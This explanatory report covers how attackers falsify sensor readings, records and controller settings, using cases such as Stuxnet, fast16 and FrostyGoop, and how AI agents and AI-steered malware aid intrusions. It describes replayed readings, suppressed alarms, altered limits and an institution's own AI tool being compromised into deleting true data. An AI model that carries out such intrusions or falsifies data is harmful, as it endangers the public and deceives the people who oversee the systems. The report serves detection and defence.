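# AI-driven tampering with official records and sensor data, and how institutions can detect it

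## How officials see events through data, and where the data can be falsified

Tampering with official records and sensor data means changing the information an institution relies on so that it no longer matches events. Someone might alter a land register, a payments ledger, a satellite image or the pressure reading from a gas pipe. Before today's AI models existed, forgers altered paper records and malicious software (malware) falsified readings from industrial instruments. AI models now write some of that malware, choose its actions while it runs, or carry out most of a break-in. Officials seldom see the events behind the data they act on, so to detect tampering, an institution has to start with how that data reaches them.

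In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor at the base measures the pressure of the water above it. A small industrial computer, called a controller or PLC, converts the pressure into a depth in metres and starts a pump when the depth falls too low. The controller sends the depth over a network to the waterworks, where a database stores it and staff watch it on an operator display, which engineers call an HMI or SCADA display. Each Monday somebody turns the week's readings into a short report, and the official responsible for the town's water reads one line of it. This chain of devices, software and people from the event to the official is called the data path.

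Suppose that on Saturday night the depth fell to 0.8 metres, and on Monday the official reads that it never fell below 3.1. The false figure could have entered at any of five places:

- At the source. The sensor or the controller produces 3.1 while the water stands at 0.8. Everything further along handles the false number correctly.
- In transit. The controller sends 0.8 and the waterworks receives 3.1.
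- In storage. The database received 0.8, and someone changed the entry afterwards. Staff on duty that night saw the true depth, but the history is now wrong.
- On the display. The database holds 0.8 and the screen shows 3.1.
- In the summary. Every system holds 0.8, and the report leaves out Saturday night or averages it away. This takes the least technical skill, and it also happens by honest mistake.

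Where the data was falsified determines which comparison will expose the change. If someone altered only the display, a technician who opens the database will find the true depth of 0.8. If they altered the reading at the source, every copy in the waterworks will show 3.1, and staff can detect the change only by looking into the tank or using a separate instrument. A controller that receives the true depth will still start the pump while staff see a false one, but a controller that receives the false depth will leave the pump off.

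Data that doesn't come from sensors can be falsified at the same points. For a welfare payment, the source is the applicant's form and the clerk who types it in, and the summary is the monthly caseload figure that a minister sees.

### Integrity, ground truth and provenance

Information security rests on three properties, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people and processes cannot access the information. Availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. Integrity means that it is accurate and complete. Copying the tank's readings breaches confidentiality, and blanking the operator display breaches availability. An integrity attack falsifies data, and the system may keep working as before.

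Specialists define integrity in different ways. NIST's glossary entry *integrity* collects some two dozen definitions. Several of them, from guidance on cryptography, require only that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. A depth reading that was already wrong when the controller produced it can still meet these definitions. A stricter definition, from guidance on satellite navigation and timing services, concerns how far users can trust the information to be correct, and includes timely warnings when they should not use it. Officials need something close to this stricter kind of integrity, but many common technical safeguards protect only against unauthorised changes.

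A record or reading is correct if it matches the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the world it is supposed to describe. For the tank, the ground truth is the water, and someone can climb up and look. The law and policy site Just Security (2015) recounts that staff at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant reportedly sat in the plant and radioed back what they saw after the Stuxnet worm had falsified their instrument readings. It adds that posting someone to watch bank accounts would be even less effective. A bank balance has no physical counterpart. Its ground truth is the payments people actually made, which an investigator can reconstruct only from other records, such as those of the payer, the payee and the other bank.

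Provenance is the documented origin of a record and the history of its changes. In NIST's glossary, it also covers ownership and location, and may cover the people and processes involved. The provenance of Saturday's depth reading would identify the sensor and its last calibration, the controller, the time of arrival and every later edit. This history narrows the search for the cause when two figures disagree. But an attacker who can edit the reading may also be able to edit its history, unless the institution keeps that history somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

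### Why false data can go unnoticed

James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, raised the problem with Congress in 2015, a year of very large data thefts that included 21.5 million personal records from the US Office of Personnel Management. In his written statement to the House intelligence committee, *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (2015), he said that public discussion had focused on the confidentiality and availability of information, but that future operations might instead change information to compromise its integrity. He warned that officials, executives and investors would make worse decisions "if they cannot trust the information they are receiving". He was more definite at the hearing, where he said "I believe we'll see more" such operations, according to Reuters' *Cyber threats to U.S. increasing in frequency and scale* (2015).

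At a conference covered in AFCEA's *Data Integrity Is the Biggest Threat in Cyberspace*, Sean Kanuck, the national intelligence officer for cyber issues, said that victims know immediately when they are denied access to their data but may not discover until later that someone has altered it. They might find out, for example, when financial records fail to balance.

Theft lies between the two. Thieves can stay hidden for a long time, but they have to move the data out, and it may surface when they sell or publish it. Changing 0.8 to 3.1 alters two digits, and no data needs to leave the building. Theft also leaves the original record correct, so decisions based on it remain sound. After an integrity attack, staff looking for trouble consult the same data that the attacker changed. If they spot an odd number, they will usually think a worn sensor or a typing error is more likely than tampering.

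Clapper said that, to succeed, such attacks would have to overcome any "institutionalized checks and balances" against manipulation, such as market monitoring and clearing in the financial sector. Clearing compares and settles the obligations of the parties to a trade, so an attacker who alters one firm's books leaves a mismatch with another party's. Kanuck's records that fail to balance are an example of the same check. The town's tank has no counterparty, so a false depth reading would go unchecked unless the waterworks compared it with something else, such as the flow through the pumps.

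The security writer Bruce Schneier had seen the integrity passage in an earlier threat assessment that year, and in *Threats to Information Integrity* (Schneier, 2015) he concluded that it pointed directly to a need for strong cryptography. He is right about part of the data path. Cryptographic checks can reveal changes made to data in transit or in storage, but a controller can sign a false depth as easily as a true one, and a signature on the database neither prevents nor reveals a misleading report.

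### How the ATT&CK catalogue classifies these attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. Its categories divide the data path a little differently from the five places above. For ordinary computer systems, the *Data Manipulation* category covers inserting, deleting or altering data to influence outcomes or hide activity. MITRE notes that attackers may be trying to affect, among other things, an organisation's understanding and decision-making. The category has three parts. Stored data manipulation changes data at rest, for instance in a database or a mail archive. Transmitted data manipulation changes data moving between systems. Runtime data manipulation changes what users see when a program fetches and displays the data.

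The hacking group that researchers call APT38 has used all three kinds of manipulation in bank thefts. According to MITRE, it created, deleted and altered records in databases used for transactions over SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. It also changed SWIFT messages on their way to a printer, which MITRE classes as transmitted data manipulation, and removed traces of fraudulent transfers from PDF documents as staff viewed them, which MITRE classes as runtime manipulation. A clerk facing all three at once could not have relied on the printout to check what was on the screen.

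ATT&CK has a separate set of categories for power stations, waterworks and factories. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) describes attacks that change the information reaching operators, briefly or over a long period, while the physical process may be in a very different state. Operators may then issue commands that damage the plant. The same false figures can also enter business analysis systems and lead managers to bad decisions. The false information can be alarming as well as reassuring. MITRE's examples include Stuxnet, which replayed earlier readings, and Industroyer, malware built to attack electricity grids, which sent an out-of-limits status that misled operators about the state of protective relays.

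Alarm suppression is a narrower attack that silences warnings while the rest of the reporting may carry on normally. MITRE's *Alarm Suppression* (2020) lists two possible aims, which are to stop an alarm from going out and to stop anyone from responding to one that comes in. Its example is the Maroochy sewage attack in Australia, in which the attacker kept alarms from reaching the central computer. At the waterworks, the display could correctly show 0.8 metres at three in the morning with nobody there to read it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes a related difficulty: protective functions are dormant most of the time, so reporting can appear fine after someone has altered them.

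The catalogue gives defenders much more help with some of these techniques than with others. For alarm suppression, MITRE's October 2026 revision describes specific signs, such as an alarm that changes to "suppressed" with no matching operator action on record. For manipulation of view, MITRE's *Detection of Manipulation of View* (2025), as revised in May 2026, states that no standard detection method exists. MITRE does recommend using a separate communication channel to validate data from the main one.

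The data manipulation category fits two of the five places poorly. Its three parts all begin once the data exists, so they do not cover tampering with a sensor or a report that omits the bad night from unaltered data. For all three, MITRE also cautions that an attacker targeting a complex system would probably need special expertise, and perhaps specialised software, usually gained by gathering information over a long period. Someone falsifying the tank's depth has to know what depth looks normal on a Saturday night in that town. AI matters here partly because it could supply some of that expertise.

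### Four ways AI can be involved

People use the phrase "AI malware" for different things. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). They ranged from ransomware built around a language model to cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 of them turned up on customers' computers, though the monitoring data ended in June 2025, before the 2026 cases below. A false depth in the database looks the same whichever kind of software put it there, but the kinds differ in when the AI makes its choices and what traces it leaves.

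An AI model that writes attack software finishes its work before the attack begins, and the finished program behaves like any other. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, from intrusions against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain AI-generated filler code that hides their purpose. LONGSTREAM's code checks the computer's daylight-saving status in 32 places, apparently to look like a routine administrative tool.

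Other software queries an AI model while it runs. This is AI-driven malware in the strict sense, because the model chooses at least part of the software's behaviour during the attack. PROMPTSPY, which Google's analysts also examined, runs on Android phones. It sends a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models, receives instructions for the next tap or swipe, and carries them out. CLOSEDQUORUM, the subject of TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), queries four different models before selecting its next action. When the model runs on an outside company's servers, defenders can look for the connection to it, and the company can close the attacker's account.

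An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to take many steps towards a goal) can also carry out the intrusion itself. The agent may run entirely on the attacker's computers, so the victim's computers need not contain any AI. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a freely available tool that does this. A person states an objective in ordinary language, and the agents go from reconnaissance to data theft with minimal further input. A second FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, lists government and law enforcement among the targets ("super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI). The signs of an agent that it lists include very fast decisions, quick reworking of failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords and other credentials. Both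 notices describe attacks that end in theft, but an intruder who can copy a record can often change it too.

These last two kinds can overlap. Google calls the part of PROMPTSPY that operates the phone an autonomous agent module, although it is part of malware on the victim's device.

In the fourth case, the AI belongs to the institution. The waterworks might use an AI system to draft the Monday report or remove implausible readings from the database, and the system might treat Saturday's 0.8 as a sensor fault and delete it. It might do this by mistake, or because somebody manipulated it. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists "rogue actions" among the risks that arise when attackers compromise the AI software an organisation uses. This can happen without any malware on the database server. The deletion appears in the log as an ordinary edit by an authorised program, so a check that looks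 only for unauthorised changes will miss it.

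## Attacks that have falsified data

Researchers and governments have documented a small number of attacks in which software falsified data that engineers or plant staff relied on. The five described here date from 2005 to 2026. In some, the false data caused the damage directly, and in others it kept staff from noticing damage the attackers were causing by other means.

### fast16: altered engineering calculations

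In April 2026, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described fast16, malware that altered the results of engineering calculations. Its build date is 30 August 2005, according to infosecge's *fast16*. The malware looked for programs that simulate physical processes with high precision and changed their code in the computer's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* lists nuclear reactors and dam design among the projects that relied on such software.

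Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, a security researcher's analysis, describes step by step how the malware falsified simulation results. The malware waited until a simulation had progressed far enough and kept track of the highest value so far. It calculated two thresholds from that peak and never updated them. It left values below the lower threshold essentially unaltered, replaced values above the upper threshold with a fixed figure the attackers had chosen in advance, and made values between the two follow a sloping straight line. The output was an artificial curve that no longer depended on the physics. The researcher guesses that the target was a simulation of how a material behaves under load, and that the aim was to make engineers think a part was stronger than it was.

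The engineers would have seen ordinary output from a program they trusted. OffSeq's *fast16* recounts SentinelLABS's finding that the malware spread through a facility so that its machines produced consistent errors. Running the calculation again on another computer might therefore not have helped. An infected second computer would not have been an independent source, meaning one that the attacker cannot falsify by the same act. The engineers needed an uninfected computer or a physical test of the part. Checking the saved results for later changes would have found nothing, because they were already wrong when the program produced them.

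Nobody has established how long fast16 was in use, or whether anyone relied on a false result to build something. A sample had been on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, since 2016. The name had also appeared in a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Paganini (2026) explains in *Fast16* that researchers studying the history of malware design found it while looking for the earliest malware with a built-in engine for Lua, a small programming language. No suspicious calculation had prompted their search.

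The evidence that a state wrote fast16 is stronger than the evidence for any particular target. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes the malware as almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and reports its use against Iran. Paganini says only that the United States may have developed it. The leak shows that the NSA knew of fast16, but the agency may have been tracking another country's malware. Iranian scientists had publicly acknowledged using LS-DYNA, a simulation program that matches some of what fast16 searched for. Reversemode thinks LS-DYNA was a likely target but has no solid evidence, and doubts that anyone will ever identify the process being simulated.

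### Stuxnet: replayed readings at an enrichment plant

Stuxnet was a worm, which is malware that copies itself from computer to computer. It attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Its purpose was to spin them out of control, and while it did this, it sent staff normal readings recorded earlier. This technique, called replay, spares the attacker from inventing plausible numbers, because the old readings already have the right range and small fluctuations. But a recording can't respond to a change that staff make on purpose, so defenders can detect replay by making a change and checking whether the readings respond.

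The plant's operation therefore looked normal to staff. If a centrifuge broke, its instrument history would show nothing unusual, so an engineer could reasonably suspect a faulty part or poor assembly. The staff who reportedly radioed from inside the plant gave managers information that did not pass through the falsified system.

Stuxnet was already spreading in 2009, so the deception may have lasted a year or more. The worm also escaped onto the internet, and researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, according to NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026), though neither country has officially claimed responsibility.

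### FrostyGoop: false measurements in a heating system

Early in 2024, attackers used the FrostyGoop malware against a municipal energy company in Ukraine. The malware sent commands to the heating controllers over Modbus, a common industrial protocol that lets a sender read or overwrite the values stored in a controller. The controllers then gave inaccurate measurements and the system malfunctioned. Unit 42's *FrostyGoop's Zoom-In* reports both effects together, so it's unclear how much of the malfunction came from equipment acting on false measurements.

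More than 600 apartment buildings lost their heating in sub-zero temperatures, regardless of what the displays showed. Residents could tell something was wrong without the company's data. Repairs took nearly two days.

Finding the cause took longer. Dragos, an industrial security company, discovered the malware in April 2024, and it became public in July. Unit 42 later found that a configuration file matching the malware had been on VirusTotal since 10 October 2023, months before the outage. The file contained only instructions to read values from a controller of the same make in Romania. As with fast16, part of the evidence was available to researchers well before anyone publicly explained it.

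Unit 42 associates the malware with Russian actors, but its technical analysis includes little that readers could use to check this. How the attackers got in is also uncertain. An open-source report attributes the intrusion to a router flaw, but Unit 42 has not confirmed this and considers it possible that the attackers reached the controllers directly over the internet.

### AA26-097A: controllers, displays and alarms in the United States

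In 2026, the FBI, CISA, NSA and four other US agencies described a wider campaign in advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The attackers copied the controllers' project files, which hold each controller's program and settings, then modified or deleted parts of the programs and altered the data on operator displays.

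At one victim, the FBI found that the attackers had loaded a project file that kept the controller's normal functions but added instructions that overrode the ones holding the process within safe limits. The agencies also report that changes disabled critical alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators.

If a town waterworks' depth reading and low-water alarm depend on the same controller, one intruder can falsify both. The alarm is then not an independent check on the reading, though staff may think of it as one.

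The original advisory, which the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF published on 7 April, listed copied project files and false displays as the impact. The update of 22 July was the first version to report that the attackers had disabled alarms and shutdowns. Either the attackers began doing this later, or investigators took three months to find and report it. A utility that checked only for the effects listed in April could have missed that its alarms were disabled.

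The disruptions began by March 2026, and the agencies link some of the attackers' servers to the group from as early as January 2025. They don't say how long any operator looked at false data. An older campaign suggests malicious programs can remain in place for years. Starting in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in the United States and replaced their legitimate programs. The July update says investigators still observe that malicious code.

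The agencies learned of the 2026 attacks by working with the victims, some of which had suffered disruption and financial loss. They describe no case in which an operator recognised a false value on a screen. Their advice on comparing a controller's program with a known good copy concerns restoring a trustworthy record.

The agencies "assess" that an Iranian-affiliated group is responsible, which is an intelligence judgement. They call the activity similar to that of CyberAv3ngers but don't say that it is the same group. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) does say so. According to the summary of its findings in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group displayed slogans on operators' screens in 2023 and has since moved on to rewriting control programs and faking the values that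 operators see. A Swiss server in Unit 42's account also appears in the agencies' July list. That suggests both are describing the same attackers, but the match is weak confirmation because Unit 42 could have started from the government's list.

### TURNTAG: changed settings

In July 2026, two waves of attacks hit industrial equipment that was reachable over the internet. One locked operators out of their systems. They noticed quickly, and some towns in Minnesota turned to backup water supplies. In the other, a group that Dragos calls STRUVITE used new malware, TURNTAG, to change the settings of machines that kept running. Dragos published its findings in December. NPR reports that the two waves hit thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, in industries including water, oil and gas, and manufacturing.

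An attacker can also change a setting and leave the readings accurate. Suppose the waterworks has an alarm that sounds when the tank falls below 1 metre, and an attacker lowers the limit to 0.2. When the depth falls to 0.8, the sensor, database and display are all correct, but no alarm sounds, and the controller reports no fault because it is following its settings. Only the limit is false, because it no longer matches the one the engineers chose. Staff could notice only if they knew the old limit and happened to compare it with the new one.

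This wave remained publicly unknown for about four months. Some operators may have found and corrected their settings without telling anyone. In November, an online persona called the American Reckoning, which presented itself as a group of activist hackers, exposed the wave by releasing material about the attacks to publicize them. Dragos examined the material, judged it genuine and used it to reconstruct the second wave.

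Attribution is weaker here than for the campaign in the US advisory. Dragos does not link STRUVITE to any state. It finds some technical overlap with CyberAv3ngers but treats the two as separate groups. Most experts consider Iran the most likely culprit for the July attacks on American water systems, according to NPR, but the US government has not accused anyone.

### What the attackers needed to know

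Stuxnet and fast16 required deep knowledge of the process under attack. According to Reversemode, such operations are almost impossible for anyone who doesn't know virtually every internal detail of the system. The false curve had to convince engineers who worked with such curves, and the replayed readings had to look right to people who watched the same instruments every day.

TURNTAG required very little of this. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that the attackers tried to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits with "little understanding of the processes behind them". He concluded that disrupting industrial equipment at scale now "depends on exposure, not skill". The machines accepted commands from the internet, so the attackers didn't need to steal passwords or break in.

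FrostyGoop is a less certain example. The malware can attack any device that uses the Modbus protocol, and Unit 42 counted more than a million such devices exposed to the internet in a single month in the autumn of 2024. But the attackers still had to know which stored values mattered in the make of heating controller they targeted, and they may have had to break into the company's network first. Exposure also does not help attackers whose malware does not work. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* dismisses a piece of AI-generated malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants because its code was broken and showed little or no knowledge of such plants.

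The campaign in AA26-097A began with exposed equipment. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the attackers needed no previously unknown software flaw, and their traffic resembled an engineer's normal session because they used legitimate engineering software. They copied the project files before changing them. A project file can show which sensor triggers which alarm and at what value a pump should stop, so the attackers got some of the expertise they lacked from the victim's own controller. A copied file could considerably shorten the information gathering that MITRE expects such attacks to need.

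More skilled attacks were not always better concealed. fast16 was built with great care and stayed out of public view for two decades. TURNTAG was crude, yet it went unreported for months because a changed limit causes no visible trouble until the process reaches that limit. FrostyGoop, by contrast, had an effect that everyone in the affected buildings could feel.

### Who was deceived

Stuxnet and the attackers in AA26-097A deceived the operators who could have shut the equipment down. TURNTAG left operators with settings that looked legitimate. FrostyGoop falsified measurements, but false readings could hardly have hidden the heating failure for long.

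fast16 came closest to deceiving people further up. Its immediate victims would have been engineers and scientists, whose conclusions go to the managers and officials running a programme. An official who reads that a design passed its simulation has no tank to look into. If the part later fails, the same simulation may persuade everyone that the design was sound and the workmanship was poor.

These cases support only part of what James Clapper told Congress in 2015. They show that attackers can falsify the data that decisions rest on, but offer little evidence that attackers have done this to influence the decisions of ministers or other senior officials. None shows an attacker choosing false data for its effect on them, although the data could still have misled them through ordinary reports.

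The accounts also do not attribute any of the falsification to an AI model. fast16 and Stuxnet predate today's models. NPR's report on TURNTAG mentions AI only as making attacks easier for hackers in general.

### Attacks that nobody has found

The published accounts of these cases do not credit any of the discoveries to a routine check that compared the data with actual conditions. Stuxnet spread too far, FrostyGoop left homes cold, and people claiming to speak for the July attackers published their own material. Researchers found fast16 while studying something else. A successful attack that stayed in one place, caused no obvious failure and attracted no publicity would probably be missing from the public record.

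Many institutions would also struggle to notice such attacks. Fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any security monitoring, and 82% of industrial network owners have no criteria for deciding when an anomaly warrants a security investigation, according to daily.dev's summary of Dragos's annual report. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in these figures, but the agencies' continued sightings of malicious code from the 2023 campaign also suggest that attacks go unnoticed.

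The count for the July attacks also grew as investigators learned more. In August, CISA knew of about 100 targeted water systems, as Eduard Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*. By December, Dragos was describing thousands of devices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CISA counted water systems and Dragos counted devices in several industries and many countries. But the August figure did not include the second wave, so it did not show the full extent of the attacks.

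Counts of attacks also depend on what people include. Dragos describes TURNTAG as the tenth kind of malware aimed at industrial control systems that it has seen since 2010. In *Understanding ICS Malware*, a Dragos paper that defines the category, Wylie (2025) cautions that such malware is a small subset of the threats to industrial systems. The attackers in AA26-097A, for instance, changed controllers with the manufacturers' own programming software, and a list of malware could leave out such an attack however many plants it affected.

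Known cases therefore probably understate the number of successful attacks, but by an unknown amount. If investigators discover a fraction *p* of successful attacks and know of *n*, the true total is about *n*/*p*. Five known attacks would imply ten in all if investigators find half of them, and 500 if they find one in a hundred. Nobody has measured *p*. The 10% figure for monitoring can't be used as an estimate of *p*, because operators of an unmonitored plant may discover an attack when equipment fails, and operators of a monitored one may miss a false reading that looks normal. The fraction probably also differs between kinds of attack. An outage is hard to overlook, while a slightly wrong simulation result may never be noticed, so known cases are not a representative sample of all successful attacks.

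There may also be no known cases because attackers seldom try to falsify data when theft or extortion pays better, and because many attempts fail. Reversemode suggests re-examining past engineering failures in certain countries with fast16 in mind. That could be worthwhile where investigators still have the original computers or can repeat the calculations on clean ones. Without such evidence, a part that broke unexpectedly is no more a sign of sabotage than it was before 2026, since parts also break because of bad materials, poor maintenance and design mistakes.

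## What AI adds to such attacks

No AI model is known to have falsified data in these attacks, so evidence about what AI adds has to come from elsewhere, mostly from break-ins that ended in theft and from laboratory tests. To make the town's official read 3.1 metres when the tank fell to 0.8, an attacker would have to:

1. get into the waterworks' systems
2. learn which stored number is the tank's depth, and what depth is normal
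3. choose false values that agree with each other, for instance for the depth, the flow and the pump's running hours
4. keep those values in agreement as the night goes on and staff react
5. cover the traces of the changes.

AI agents have broken into real organisations, and in laboratories they have operated unfamiliar industrial equipment. The claim that they could also choose false values and keep them consistent is mostly inference.

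### Getting in

Attackers have used ARTEX, the free tool whose AI agents carry out break-ins, since at least August 2026. Their targets include governments, banks, hospitals and energy companies, according to the FBI's November notice, which appears in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (rights like a system administrator's) in under three hours. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

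ARTEX has no AI model of its own and sends its work to outside models, most often low-cost ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) reports that a CISA guide names four other AI attack frameworks and links such tools to incidents at federal, state and local government bodies.

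In laboratory tests for Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, an American consulting firm's ranking of AI models, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. An attacker may not need a top model, though. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in an earlier edition, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive added software undermined the ranking. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, and it had not levelled off.

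The FBI describes the ARTEX attacks only up to the theft of data, so they are evidence for this first step but not for the later ones. It named no victims in its December notice (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

### Learning what the data means

Lack of knowledge about a plant has long limited attackers more than lack of access. In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that AI was lowering this barrier. They reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and write the memory of Siemens controllers in the United States. The agencies think the attackers were probably reading the controllers to understand each plant and prepare for later changes. They also observed some writes to memory, possibly to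 test the tools, but reported no disruption and no false readings on displays. They attributed the scripts to AI, but this does not establish whether a person or a model worked out what the values in memory meant.

The agencies have not attributed the campaign to anyone. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, called it "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half takes little effort (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). That may be true if the attacker only wants to stop a pump, but it takes more work to stop the pump while making the operator's display show a believable night of pumping.

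In at least one real attack, an AI model helped choose the target. In January 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Claw Times reports Dragos's finding that Claude identified the industrial control systems as valuable without anyone telling it to look for them. Tampering with the data in those systems would take much more specific knowledge, such as which stored number is the depth of a tank.

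Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios that Booz Allen tested in its isolated laboratory. They started from a compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They changed course when something blocked them. They also moved physical equipment, which required them to learn what at least some of the controllers' values did.

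Frenos measured planning instead, giving 10 AI models information about industrial targets and asking them to assemble the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan.

| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | roughly 90% |
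| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

These figures could overstate or understate what the models can do. The models received information that a real attacker would first have to collect, and a plan that looks right may fail on real equipment. But the researchers used a simple setup, and Frenos's Harry Thomas said a better one could have helped the models. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test. It also sells security testing to the industries concerned.

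An attack prepared with AI can still go wrong when it reaches the equipment. Researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt an attack program from one model of WAGO controller to another. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and it ended up ruining the device, according to *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026). A saboteur might count that as success, but a dead controller can't send false readings, and its failure soon brings a technician.

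*Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) examined 883 attack scripts that AI models had written for controllers and found that 20.4% included a software library that public documentation doesn't list as suitable for the intended manufacturer's devices. The strictest count, which leaves out unclear targets and libraries the script never used to communicate, was 14.2%. Nearly all the mismatched scripts in a smaller sample used real libraries and real commands, so a check for invented names would have missed them. Neither a mismatch nor its absence proves whether a script works.

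The security company Kaspersky also expects public AI models to narrow the knowledge gap, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). It thinks that engineers are putting their plants' problems to these models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the information that accumulates there. A company can reduce this predicted risk by controlling what its staff upload.

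### The dispute over ZionSiphon

In April 2026, the security company Darktrace presented ZionSiphon, AI-generated malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants, as a threat to water systems. The malware was meant to interfere with chlorine dosing and water pressure, but Dragos dismissed it as broken. Darktrace based its case partly on a trend of "growing experimentation", which the malware's combination of spreading, scanning and sabotage functions highlights, according to an assessment quoted by The Hacker News (2026).

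Dragos objected that nearly all the water-treatment details in the code were invented. ZionSiphon looked for desalination software using program names and folders that don't exist, which Dragos thinks a language model probably guessed. News reports had noted that a small correction would make the malware run. Dragos replied that the corrected version would still fail, and that a working attack would require its developers to study desalination and then the particular plant. It estimated that this would take "easily months of effort", probably including a break-in to collect information. It also argued that spending time on ZionSiphon leaves defenders less time for groups that have actually entered such plants.

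DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* (2026), a third analysis, supports Dragos on the main point. It found that the malware checks whether it is in Israel, but an error makes the check fail everywhere, after which the malware often deletes itself. The malware's values for chlorine and pressure are fixed in advance, and it has no way to receive instructions or react to the plant. DomainTools credits the malware's makers with a better understanding of water treatment than Dragos does, and is less sure that AI wrote parts of the code. It also raises the possibility that the malware, which contains a message about poisoning the people of Tel Aviv and Haifa, was partly meant to be found, in which case it could frighten officials without affecting any controller.

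Dragos was right about ZionSiphon, but its argument is a weaker guide to what AI can do now. The sample first appeared on 29 June 2025, before the release of the newest models in the tests described above, and whoever wrote it seems to have had no access to a real plant. A model without such access has to guess folder names, but an agent inside the victim's network can list the real ones, and can try again when something fails, as the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory did.

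Attackers still need to study the particular victim. But the attackers in AA26-097A copied project files that contain much of the necessary information, and an agent could read such files far faster than a person. A laboratory is probably simpler than a working desalination plant, so 16 minutes is not a realistic estimate for the whole job, but institutions shouldn't count on having months.

### Choosing the false values

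Neither FBI notice reports falsified records, and the agencies' account of the Siemens campaign does not mention staff being shown false values. These attacks are therefore not public examples of an AI system choosing the figures that deceived a decision-maker.

The ZionSiphon malware comes closest to a case of AI faking sensor readings. If a model helped write it, the model may have chosen the chlorine and pressure values. But those values were settings meant to disrupt the plant rather than readings meant to reassure anyone, and the malware never got far enough to apply them.

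Attackers also have good alternatives to AI at this step. Stuxnet replayed old readings, and fast16 used a fixed formula. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) described malware steered by AI as still largely experimental, or as doing things that ordinary programmed rules could do as easily. The ARTEX attacks have since made that assessment look dated for break-ins, but it still holds up for inventing a single false reading. A short program given a month of tank depths can produce plausible readings for another night.

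### Keeping many records consistent

A single false reading seldom stands alone. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and starts Saturday night at 3.1 metres. By the time the true depth reaches 0.8, 230 cubic metres of water have left:

(3.1 − 0.8) m × 100 m² = 230 m³

If the depth record stays at 3.1, the flow meters will show 230 cubic metres leaving a tank whose recorded level never fell. The attacker can lower the recorded outflow, but then it will disagree with customers' meters. If the attacker invents pumping to replace the water, that will conflict with the pump's electricity use. A night technician may have written "low pressure, east side" in the logbook, and three residents may have telephoned to complain. When the waterworks refills the tank on Sunday, 230 cubic metres will flow into a tank that was already full according to the depth record.

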